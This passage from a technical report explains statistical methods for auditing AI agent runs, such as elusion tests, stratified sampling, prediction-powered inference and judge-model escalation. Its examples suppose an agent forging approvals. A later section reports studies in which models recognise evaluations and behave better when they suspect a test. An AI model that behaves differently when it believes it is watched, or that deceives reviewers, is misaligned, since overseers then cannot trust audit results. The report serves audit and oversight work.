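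The simplest elusion test accepts the search if the sample contains no relevant documents and rejects it otherwise. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (2017) notes that this test often rejects good searches. In an AI audit, a company that wants to rule out a hidden violation rate of 1 percent must find no violations in a sample of 299 cases. If the true rate is only 0.25 percent, a quarter of that limit, the sample will still contain a violation more than half the time.

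A company that fails in this way will be tempted to adjust the check and try again. This is common practice in law, and Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, a manual for document review software, tells users to keep training a program with a high elusion rate until the rate is acceptable. But each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the true rate stays at 1 percent because none of the adjustments help. Each test then has a 5 percent chance of passing, but the chance of at least one pass is 23 percent in five attempts and 40 percent in ten. A company that reported only the last test would still claim 95 percent confidence.

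Stopping when an estimate first reaches its target has the same flaw. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives an example in which reviewers want to find half of the relevant documents in a collection. They draw a random sample of relevant documents in advance and stop the search when it has found half of the sample. With a sample of 10, the search stops, on average, after finding only about 45 percent of the collection's relevant documents.

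One fix is to divide the permitted chance of error among the tests. The company could allow a 2.5 percent chance of error on the first test, 1.25 percent on the second, and keep halving it for each later test. The total chance of error then stays below 5 percent, however many tests the company runs. To rule out a rate of 1 percent, the first test needs 368 clean passes, the second 437 and the third 505. Each test needs newly drawn runs, because a check that someone has adjusted to handle a particular 300 runs will do unusually well on them.

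Dimm's solution is a single test with several planned stages. His main example tests whether a search's recall is above or below 75 percent. Reviewers first draw 25 relevant documents at random from the whole collection. They accept the search if it had found at least 24 of them and reject it if it had found 14 or fewer. Otherwise they enlarge the sample to 50, then 100, 200 and finally 400, with stricter limits at each stage. Dimm chose the limits so that a search with recall below 70 percent has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing across all stages combined. Testing a search with 90 percent recall takes about 50 relevant documents on average, and testing one with exactly 75 percent recall takes about 272.

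Lewis and colleagues fix the stopping point before the search starts. Reviewers draw a random sample of relevant documents and hide it from the people doing the search. If the sample contains 30 documents, the search stops when it has found 28 of them, which gives 95 percent confidence that it has found at least 80 percent of all relevant documents. An older version, the Target rule, uses 10 documents and requires the search to find all of them. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) extends that rule to other recall goals, and its formula agrees with the rule of three. Finding all 10 limits the missed share to about 3/10, so recall is at least about 70 percent. In an AI audit, this approach would suit a team that wants to find most of the violations rather than estimate their rate. But if 1 run in 100 is a violation, reviewers must read about 3,000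 random runs to collect a hidden sample of 30.

Other methods let the auditor look at the results after every run and stop at any point. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the violation rate is below some limit, gaining money on each clean run and losing money on each violation. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the bets do not favour the gambler, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars and claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit.

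For a limit of 1 percent, one reasonable bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.005 after a clean run and by 0.505 after a violation. The gambler reaches 20 dollars after 601 clean runs if there are no violations, and needs about 137 more clean runs for each violation. The 601 runs are about twice the 299 of the fixed test, but the audit can still succeed after a violation. With a larger bet, the gambler would need fewer clean runs but lose more money on each violation.

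Li and colleagues mix many sizes of bet and many starting times. They also apply the method to the chance that the next run contains a previously unseen kind of failure. On records of real coding sessions with 538 kinds of failure, their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that this chance was below 10 percent. For a fixed set, such as the 9,400 passes on file, *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) provides intervals that are also valid whenever the auditor stops.

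Whichever of these rules an auditor uses, they must choose it before seeing the results and record every attempt. An auditor who discards an unfavourable sample and restarts the count is again testing until the check passes.

### Bounding rare violations

The rule of three shows how quickly the required sample grows as the failure rate to be ruled out falls. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, lists the number of trials without a failure needed at 95 percent confidence: 29 for a failure rate of 10 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000. The formula behind these figures gives 299,572 for 1 in 100,000.

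*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an average legal reviewer can read about 300 documents a day. At that speed, one person would need 10 days to bound a rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 1,000 days to bound a rate of 1 in 100,000. Agent transcripts can be much longer than a typical email, so reviewing them could take far longer.

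These totals also assume every run is clean. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, a sample of 2,995 will be clean only 22 percent of the time. One violation raises the number of runs needed to about 4,740.

To check for a rate of 1 in 1,000, the company can read somewhat fewer runs because its set is limited. That rate would mean about nine hidden violations among the 9,400 passes. To rule out 10 or more, reviewers need about 2,430 clean runs rather than 2,995, since they will have read a quarter of the set. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about a tenth of a violation in the runs on file, which is impossible, so it can only describe how the agent behaves in general. Even if reviewers read all 10,000 runs and found no violations, the bound on the agent's underlying rate would be about 3 in 10,000, and only if the runs were independent and typical of its later use. Reviewers can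 sometimes do better by drawing more of the runs that a judge model scores as suspicious, provided they account for the uneven sampling in the calculation.

### When readers make mistakes

Every bound so far assumes that readers recognise every violation they read. If they notice only a share *s* of violations, a clean sample bounds *s* × *p*, the rate of violations they would notice. The auditor has to divide that bound by *s* to get a bound on *p*, the rate of all violations.

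Violations that reviewers miss can make a large difference to the results. Grossman and Cormack cite two studies in which human reviewers found on average 59.3 and 50.3 percent of the relevant documents. Those figures are for legal relevance, which is often a matter of opinion, and reviewers may do better or worse with agent transcripts. If the company's reviewers noticed 59.3 percent of violations, the bound for the passes would rise from 115 to 194 runs, and the bound for the undecided runs from 88 to 149. The overall bound would rise from 3.0 to 4.4 percent, and the best estimate from 1.5 to 1.8 percent. The number of clean runs needed to bound a rate of 1 in 1,000 would rise from 2,995 to about 5,050.

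Samples with few or no violations are especially sensitive to such mistakes. Dimm notes that a single borderline document can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Reviewers may also become less alert when almost everything they read is clean, or when they know it is supposed to be.

O'Halloran and colleagues found signs of this in a real Irish lawsuit. Barristers searched for relevant documents with a commercial tool, then ran elusion tests on the remaining documents. An independent reviewer also read samples from every part of the collection without knowing how the barristers had classified them. For five of the topics, the recall estimates from the elusion tests were 16 to 36 percentage points higher than those from the blind review. For a sixth, the elusion test estimate was 14 points lower.

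Reader bias is probably only part of the explanation. When an independent reviewer reread the documents from the elusion tests, the recall estimate fell for two of the five topics, stayed the same for one and rose for two. O'Halloran and colleagues point to a second problem, which is that the elusion test treats every document that the barristers had marked relevant as correctly marked. (Two of the paper's five authors, Grossman and Cormack, also developed the tool that the study compared with the commercial one.)

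Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing samples from all the groups before an independent person reads them. In the email audit, the reader would receive passes, fails and undecided runs in random order, with the automated verdicts removed. The reader would then have no reason to expect a clean run, and the confirmed fails would give a rough estimate of how often the reader misses a violation. That estimate may be too low, since violations that a judge model caught could also be easier for people to see.

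Readers also make the opposite mistake and report violations in clean runs. These errors take less work to correct than missed violations, because a second person needs to check only the few runs that the first reader flagged, not reread all the apparently clean ones. A second reading helps only with violations that a careful person could recognise. If the agent forged approvals that looked genuine in the transcript, every reader would pass those runs, and no number of clean readings could put an upper limit on how often this happened.

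## Using automated scores to choose cases for human review

A simple random sample doesn't use the judge model's scores, which are often higher where violations are more likely. Suppose the judge model in the email audit scores every run from 0 to 1 for the chance that it is a violation. Suppose also that the 9,400 passes include 72 hidden violations, which is consistent with finding none in the sample of 300, and that violations are more common among runs with higher scores.

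| Score band | Passes | Hidden violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Middle | 1,200 | 24 | 2% |
| Low | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% |

Reviewers can see the scores but not the last two columns, and they have time to read 300 transcripts.

### Four ways to spend the same budget

If reviewers read the highest scores first, they get through the whole high band and the top 100 runs of the middle band. They find all 40 violations in the high band and probably two or more in the middle one. Like other targeted reviews, this shows that violations exist but gives no rate: with 9,100 passes unread, the total could be anywhere from 42 to 9,142. The rule also depends on violations looking suspicious to the judge model. A run with a well-forged approval could score close to 0, and nobody would read it. (An experiment with planted saboteurs, covered later, had people read high-scoring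 transcripts.)

Reading the least confident verdicts first means starting with the runs where the judge model came closest to the opposite verdict. If every score below 0.5 counts as a pass, the least confident passes are the highest-scoring ones, so reviewers read the same 300 runs as they would if they chose by highest score. The two rules differ if confidence is measured another way, such as by how often repeated judgments agree. They also differ if the review includes fails, because the highest scores then belong to runs the check has already failed. Reading the least confident verdicts first can also show that a violation exists, but it can't be used to estimate a rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) warns that this rule under-represents errors made with high confidence.

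Reviewers can estimate the overall violation rate by sampling runs at random within each score band. They draw from the bands in proportion to their size, taking 7 runs from the high band, 38 from the middle and 255 from the low. They then multiply the violation rate in each sample by its band's share of all runs and add the results. On average, they find only two or three violations in these samples.

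Reviewers can do both jobs at once if they give suspicious runs a higher, known probability of selection. For example, they could draw 48 runs from the high band, 101 from the middle band and 151 from the low band.

| Rule | Shows a violation exists | Estimates a rate | Violations found on average | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | Yes | No | about 42 | no estimate |
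| Least confident first | Yes | No | about 42 | no estimate |
| Random within bands, in proportion | If the sample contains one | Yes | 2 | 43 |
| Unequal known probabilities | Almost certainly here | Yes | 12 | 28 |

The typical error is the standard error of the estimated total, measured in runs, when the true total is 72. A simple random sample of 300 runs would have a typical error of 47, and reviewers would need to read about 800 runs to reduce it to 28.

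*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) also distinguishes estimating performance from finding failures. It takes prompts that produced no failure in a few attempts and ranks them for further attempts, without first estimating each prompt's failure rate.

### Weighting the results

When reviewers sample suspicious runs more often, the raw violation rate in the sample is misleading, as it is in a targeted review. If they find 10 violations in the high band, 2 in the middle and none in the low, the raw rate is 4 percent, which would imply 376 hidden violations.

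*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this. If a run had a one in four chance of selection, it stands for four runs. In general, let *yᵢ* be 1 if run *i* is a violation and 0 if not, let *πᵢ* be its probability of selection, and let *N* be the number of runs in the set. The estimated rate is

*v̂* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ*/*πᵢ*), summed over the runs that people read.

A violation adds 1/*πᵢ* to the sum with probability *πᵢ* and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the scores are poor, provided every run has some chance of selection. Reviewing the highest scores first breaks this condition because it gives most runs no chance.

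In the example, each high-band run that people read stands for 200/48, or about 4.2 runs, and each middle-band run for about 11.9. The estimate is 10 × 4.2 + 2 × 11.9, or about 65 hidden violations, which is 0.7 percent. Each low-band run stands for 53, so finding one violation there would have raised the estimate to 118.

### Dividing the budget among bands

The estimate is most precise when reviewers read more runs from bands that are larger and whose runs differ more from one another. If band *h* contains *N*ₕ runs with a violation rate of *p*ₕ, the standard deviation within the band is *S*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). *Neyman allocation* makes each band's share of the budget proportional to *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ. In the email audit, *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ is 80 for the high band, 168 for the middle and 253 for the low, which gives the quotas of 48, 101 and 151.

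Auditors don't know *S*ₕ in advance, so they have to guess it from the scores, an earlier audit or a first round of reading. If they wrongly assume that the low band is almost clean, they will read too little of it.

Neyman allocation can also be the wrong choice if the company needs an upper bound on violations. If reviewers find no violations in a sample of 151 low-band runs, the band could still contain up to 157 at 95 percent confidence. With a clean sample of 255, that limit falls to 93. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, Neyman allocation minimizes the variance of the estimate, but proportional allocation gives the tightest version of a worst-case guarantee that assumes nothing about the violation rates.

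### Prediction-powered inference

Scores can also improve the estimate after people have read the sample. Suppose the company has a second rule that the agent must tell the user whenever it sends an email. The judge model reports a violation in 3,000 of the 10,000 runs, or 30 percent. Reviewers then read 200 of the 10,000 runs, chosen at random, and find violations in 70, or 35 percent. The judge model had reported violations in 56 of the same 200, or 28 percent.

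*Prediction-powered inference* combines these figures in two steps. It starts with the judge's average over all the runs, which is 30 percent. It then adds the average difference between the human and automated verdicts in the random sample, which is 35 − 28, or 7 points. The estimate is 37 percent. If *f* is the judge's score and *y* the human label, the formula is

*v̂* = (average of *f* over all *N* cases) + (average of *y* − *f* over the *n* cases read).

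The result is higher than the 35 percent that reviewers found because the sample happened to contain a smaller proportion of reported violations than the full set. The judge and the reviewers tend to agree, so the sample probably underrepresented real violations too.

This method is more precise than using human labels alone when *y* − *f* varies less from case to case than *y* does. Suppose that in the sample, the judge missed 20 violations and reported 6 that weren't there. The variance of *y* − *f* is then about 0.125, compared with 0.228 for *y*, and the 95 percent margin of error shrinks from 6.5 points to 4.9. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 360 of them.

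A later version called PPI++ decides how heavily to rely on the judge. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, write it as

*v̂* = (average of *y* over the cases read) + λ × (average of *f* over all cases − average of *f* over the cases read).

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best weight in the example is about 0.75, which gives an estimate of 36.5 percent. With enough labels, the tuned version is at least as precise as human labels alone, even if the judge is useless.

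How much it helps depends on ρ, the correlation between judge and human labels. According to Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, *n* human labels are worth about

*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

labels without a judge. In the example, ρ² is about 0.5, so 200 labels are worth about 395. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which labels are worth roughly one and a half times as much, and not bothering with a judge below 0.2.

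Martinon and colleagues tried the method on 568 records of AI agents at work, which experts had labelled as safe or risky. The experts found a risk in 52.5 percent of the records, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged one in 65.5 percent. With prediction-powered inference, 100 expert labels gave an estimate as precise as 143 expert labels would have given alone. Sampling more of the records where the judge's scores were uncertain raised this figure to 148, and dividing the sample by type of application, such as finance or programming, raised it to 157. The judge's uncorrected average had the narrowest interval, but it was centred on the wrong value.

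A judge's verdicts still need correction even when the judge seems accurate. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge's agreement with people was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Comparisons based on its raw verdicts still found a difference between identical systems about 37 percent of the time, although the intended error rate was 5 percent.

When violations are rare, the untuned formula can do worse than ignoring the judge. If only 1.5 percent of runs are violations, the variance of the human labels is about 0.015. A judge that wrongly fails 2 percent of clean runs disagrees with people at a rate of at least about 0.02, which is higher than that variance.

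The usual formula also fails when reviewers and judge agree on every run in the sample, as they did on the 300 clean passes. The correction is then zero and so is the calculated margin of error, even though the upper bound on the violation rate for a sample with no violations is almost 1 percent. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the sample, one in each direction. For very rare violations, the exact binomial bound is safer.

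Both guides set minimum sample sizes. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 for ordinary intervals, and at least 50 in each band if the sample is divided into bands. Reviewers must also draw the labelled cases at random, and developers must not tune the judge on those cases.

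### Sampling gains and estimation gains

An auditor who has already used the scores to choose the sample may gain little by using them again in the estimate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026), Liu, Zou and colleagues measured the effect of each use separately. They took collections that people had labelled in full, hid the labels, and let each method request a limited number, usually a quarter. The data included 5,535 comparisons between chatbot answers. It also included 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, which people had labelled by whether the cited evidence supported each answer.

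Drawing the sample from ten score bands greatly reduced the mean squared error. Without the bands, the error was 62 percent higher for one set of comparisons and nearly three times as high for one question-answering system. For comparison, doubling the number of labels roughly halves this error. The benefit disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores.

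With score bands, even the best possible fixed linear correction, calculated afterwards from the full set of labels, reduced the estimate's error by only another 1.0 to 5.3 percent. Without score bands, similar corrections to the chatbot comparisons reduced the error by up to 38 percent. The bands and the correction use mostly the same information, so an auditor needs only one of them.

Setting quotas by the judge's uncertainty was riskier than sampling proportionally. It reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5 percent, but raised it by 71.7 percent for another. In that case, the top band's scores were close to 1, which implied that the answers hardly varied, so the band's quota fell from 25 labels to 5. But people had rejected 23 percent of those answers. When Liu and colleagues made the judge's probabilities less extreme, the error fell in 20 of 27 tests, mostly because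 the quotas moved back towards proportional.

They also tested pilots, in which people label part of the sample first and the results determine where the remaining labels go. For all 19 systems, the first pilot rule did worse than quotas based on scores alone. A compromise between the two sets of quotas did better for 17 of them, but its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88.1 to 93.5 percent of the time. One reason is that the first labels in a band affect how many more labels people collect there, so averaging them all together can bias the result.

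Fewer score bands work better when there are few human labels. When 100 labels were spread across four task groups with ten bands each, 30 of the 40 bands received only two labels, and using five bands per group gave a lower error. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten bands, fixing proportional quotas in advance, taking a weighted average of the human labels and skipping the pilot.

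This is sensible advice for an auditor with no earlier labels. The email audit would probably benefit more from unequal quotas than most of these collections did, assuming nearly all of its low-band runs are clean. But the auditor can't check that assumption without reading low-band runs, and being wrong about it would seriously harm the audit.

### When a judge saves human labels

Choi and colleagues' study, also from October 2026, compared two uses of a fixed number of human labels. In direct auditing, people check some of a model's answers. In assisted auditing, people measure a judge model's error rates, and the judge then checks a much larger set of answers. The study used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the researchers could simulate the human checks thousands of times.

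For direct auditing, they sorted the answers into bands by the model's reported confidence. This confidence was often far too high. On one set of questions with images, all eight models were overconfident, by 10 to 60 percentage points on average. The bands were still useful because more confident answers were usually right more often. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy, which was 80.5 percent, was 2.46 points with proportional quotas and 2.41 with ideal Neyman quotas. Giving every band the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers fell into one or two bands. That was worse than using no bands, since a simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points.

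For assisted auditing, let *s* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *a* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the judge accepts a share *q* of all answers, the model's accuracy is

(*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

On the questions with images, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84.4 percent of correct answers and 40.2 percent of wrong ones. If it accepted 60 percent of a model's answers, the model's accuracy would be about 45 percent. This calculation divides by the 44.2-point gap between the two acceptance rates, so each point of error in the overall acceptance rate changes the estimated accuracy by about 2.3 points.

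Eight models judged one another's answers, making 56 pairs of judge and answering model. Assisted auditing needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit in only 6 of these pairs on the text questions, and in none on the questions with images. The best pair needed about 31 percent fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as direct auditing. Because GPT-5.5 is usually right, a judge can reach high accuracy on its answers by accepting nearly all of them.

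The cost of running the judge reduces the savings further. In the six favourable cases, using the judge was cheaper than direct auditing only if a human label cost more than $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55, depending on the pair. In the other 50, the judge was not cheaper at any label price. These figures still favour using the judge, because they leave out the cost of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to measure its error rates.

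This result is consistent with the gains from prediction-powered inference because the two methods use human labels differently. Assisted auditing uses them only to measure the judge's errors, while prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence about the rate. If half the answers that GPT-5.5 judges in the image example were correct, assisted auditing would need about 3.7 times as many human labels as a simple random audit. In the same case, using PPI++ with a very large set of judged answers would make 100 human labels as informative as about 126 in a simple random audit.

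*Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judge models for agents that handle transactions, argues that a measured miss rate should be used to correct the reported quality figure, not just appear beside it, and uses the same formula as Choi and colleagues. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restrict the error rates to bands that the human labels make plausible. The restriction adds a small bias but reduces random variation. Without the bands, their mean squared error was up to 9 percent lower than that of other methods, and with the bands it was up to about 30 percent lower, mainly when labels were scarce.

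The analysis also shows why false alarms matter so much in an audit of rare failures. In a simplified version of the method, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate distorts the estimate (1 − *v*)/*v* times as much as an equal error in the assumed detection rate, where *v* is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1.5 percent, the distortion is about 66 times as large.

### Escalation with a guarantee

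An auditor may want to know which automated verdicts to accept. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method for deciding this. A judge model compares two answers and predicts which one most people would prefer. If its confidence is above a threshold, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the system passes the comparison to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, it declines to answer.

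The auditor sets the threshold using a calibration set of a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged. The auditor first chooses an acceptable rate of disagreement with people, say 20 percent, and an acceptable chance that the actual rate is higher, say 10 percent. The auditor then starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, counts the disagreements among the comparisons above it, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate. The auditor repeats this while lowering the threshold step by step, and keeps the last value before the bound goes above 20 percent.

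Suppose that at one threshold the judge answers 300 of 500 calibration cases, and its answers differ from people's answers on 50. The observed disagreement rate is 16.7 percent and the bound is about 19.8 percent, which is below the limit, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, the judge answers 350 cases and 63 of its answers differ. The observed rate of 18 percent is still below the limit, but the bound of about 20.9 percent is above it, so the procedure returns to the previous threshold.

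With the bound, the method reached a target of 85 percent agreement in 91 percent of 1,000 random splits of data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone reached the target in only 54 percent of the splits.

When the target was 80 percent agreement with people, the method exceeded it while judging 79.1 percent of the comparisons. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's 77.8 percent of the time when it judged every comparison. Two cheaper models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, gave 88.1 percent of the accepted verdicts. All of these models are now old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model is the judge.

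The guarantee covers only average agreement on the comparisons that the system answers. Calibration counts only disagreements above the threshold, so it doesn't limit errors in the 20.9 percent of comparisons that the system declines. If agreement on the answered comparisons is exactly 80 percent, agreement over the whole set could be anywhere from 63 to 84 percent, depending on agreement on the rest. People also agreed less with one another on the declined comparisons. In a test with a 90 percent target, an average of 81.5 percent of annotators chose the majority answer on these, compared with 90.2 percent on the answered ones. Sending a declined case to one person may therefore not settle it.

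The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating the method on answers from some chatbots and evaluating it on answers from others. It still reached its target more than 90 percent of the time, although it answered slightly fewer comparisons.

Agreement with human reviewers is a weak standard when violations are rare. An estimated 98.5 percent of the runs in the email audit are clean, so a judge that confidently passed every run would agree with people 98.5 percent of the time and find no violations. An auditor using this method should calibrate passes separately and set an upper bound on the share of passes that are actually violations. That requires as many human labels as any other bound on hidden violations.

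Three papers from 2026 improve parts of the method. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* trains a separate confidence estimator and meets an 85 percent target more reliably on four datasets. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* deals with choices among more than two answers, where higher confidence does not reliably mean less disagreement, so the original guarantee can fail. Its solution is to draw up a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, then either choose from it or decline. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, an uncertain judge first searches the web for evidence, which could help when a case is undecided because information is missing. If the judge is still uncertain, it flags the case for human review, but the experiments excluded those cases. All three guarantees apply only to the cases the judge answers.

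Setting the threshold also requires labels from the kind of material the audit covers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which passes uncertain cases to a stronger judge, sets its threshold on labelled items from the same workload. Every judge model it tested was confident but had close to chance accuracy when judging prose without a reference answer. A threshold carried over from easier material would have accepted many of those verdicts.

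## From checked cases to claims about the whole system

The email audit put an upper bound of 3.0 percent on the share of the 10,000 recorded runs in which the agent broke the rule. The company probably wants to make a different claim, for example that customers can use the agent for a year without it leaking an unapproved document. To support that claim, the company has to show that the recorded runs resemble real use and convert the rate per run into a risk per customer or per year. If it checked parts of the system separately, it also has to show that they are safe together. If it relies on one check to catch what another missed, it has to know how often both miss the same thing.

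### When use differs from testing

If the 10,000 runs were independent draws from a steady stream of tasks, the bound for the whole stream would be only a few tenths of a percentage point above 3.0 percent. But customers may give the agent tasks that the tests rarely included.

*Total variation distance* measures how much two sources of runs differ. Let *P*(*A*) be the probability that a test run belongs to some set *A*, and *Q*(*A*) the probability that a run in real use does. The distance *d* is the largest gap between the two for any set of runs:

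*d* = max over all sets *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

The runs that break the rule are one such set, so the gap for that set can't be larger than *d*. Therefore

violation rate in use ≤ violation rate in testing + *d*.

Suppose the agent attaches a file made by its own code in 5 percent of test runs and 15 percent of real ones, and nothing else differs. Then *d* is 10 percentage points, and the bound rises from 3.0 to 13.0 percent.

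The rate would rise by the full 10 points only if all the extra runs were violations and all the runs they replaced were clean. If the agent breaks the rule in 10 percent of runs with such files and 1 percent of other runs, its overall rate goes from 1.45 to 2.35 percent. An auditor who knows how the mix will change can reweight the results this way and get a much tighter answer than the bound with *d*, which is for changes that nobody has described.

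Comparing logs can't establish that *d* is small. If test runs and real runs differ by 10 points on one feature, *d* is at least 10 points. If they match on length, tools and file type, they may still differ in something nobody measured. So an auditor who calculates *d* from chosen features gets only a lower limit, and needs an assumption about how people will use the system to get an upper limit.

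The company could make that assumption easier to defend by limiting its claim to the kinds of task it tested and having the software refuse all others. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

### When the agent recognises a test

An agent may behave differently on the same task if something about the setting suggests a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an AISI test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The same figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

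The model may have considered the possibility without acting on it. If it did act on it, 96 percent of the test runs show how the model behaves under a suspicion that may be much less common in ordinary use. A larger sample would not fix this, because it would contain more runs of the same kind.

The difference between tests and real use can be large. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared six models in a test of whether models respect warnings with the same models in roughly similar situations from real programming sessions. Depending on the model, mentions of being tested appeared in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. The gap was therefore at least 33.5 points for every model, and *d* must be at least as large. If the email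 agent's tests differed from its real use by that much, the worst-case bound would be at least 36.5 percent.

The models did 10.2 to 37.4 points worse in the test than in real use. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have affected their behavior. They respected the warning in 61.3 percent of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8 percent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between test cases and real ones is approximate and that six models is a small sample. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore help a developer choose between models even if the rate it measures differs from the rate in real use.

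Checks can also underestimate how often a behaviour occurs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. An auditor who had seen only the labelled version would have underestimated the unlabelled rate by a factor of about five. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The work covered one task over a few days, and peralice calls it tentative.

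So the useful measurement is how much the violation rate changes when the cues change, and developers don't always publish it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, a judge model found signs inside the network that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the results for the effect of test awareness.

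Some evaluators have decided that models' awareness of being tested leaves them with little to report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo saw so much of this awareness that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Building tests from real conversations is a partial remedy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers take past conversations, remove identifying details, keep the opening and have a new model write the next reply. The method correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time for types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The paper also reports that models showed awareness of testing about as often in these replays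 as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. Agents are harder to replay because another model has to simulate the replies from their tools, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. The conversations also come from past users, so the method doesn't cover new kinds of use.

### From one action to a whole deployment

A low rate per action can still mean that most deployments contain a failure. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1 percent of its actions and a deployment consists of 1,000 actions. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

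1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because the actions in a deployment share instructions, files and earlier mistakes. The table shows three ways failures could be spread over many deployments, all with an average failure rate of 0.1 percent per action.

| Pattern of failures | Deployments with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Independent | 63% |
| Every action fails in one deployment out of 1,000 | 0.1% |
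| Exactly one action fails in each deployment | 100% |

The *union bound* gives an upper limit that holds for any pattern. If *pᵢ* is the chance that action *i* fails, then

chance of at least one failure ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*.

The sum of the actions' failure probabilities is never lower than the probability of at least one failure, because it counts a deployment with several failures more than once. For 1,000 actions that each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the sum is 100 percent, which is too high to be useful. For 100 such actions, it is 10 percent, close to the 9.5 percent chance of at least one failure if failures are independent.

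The union bound guarantees at most a 1 percent chance of failure over 1,000 actions if the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 per action. Showing this rate at 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 clean actions, by the formula for clean samples. The auditor could instead treat each 1,000-action deployment as one case and read 299 clean deployments. This takes about the same amount of reading but requires no assumption about how failures within a deployment are related. The deployments must still be independent and typical of real use.

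The email audit already works this way, because each case it checks is a whole run. The same arithmetic applies when a customer runs the agent many times. At the best estimate of 1.5 percent, a customer with 1,000 runs should expect about 15 violations, and if the runs are independent, the chance of none is less than one in a million. To promise that customer at most a 5 percent chance of any violation, the company would need a violation rate of at most 1 in 20,000 runs. Showing that would take about 60,000 runs without a violation.

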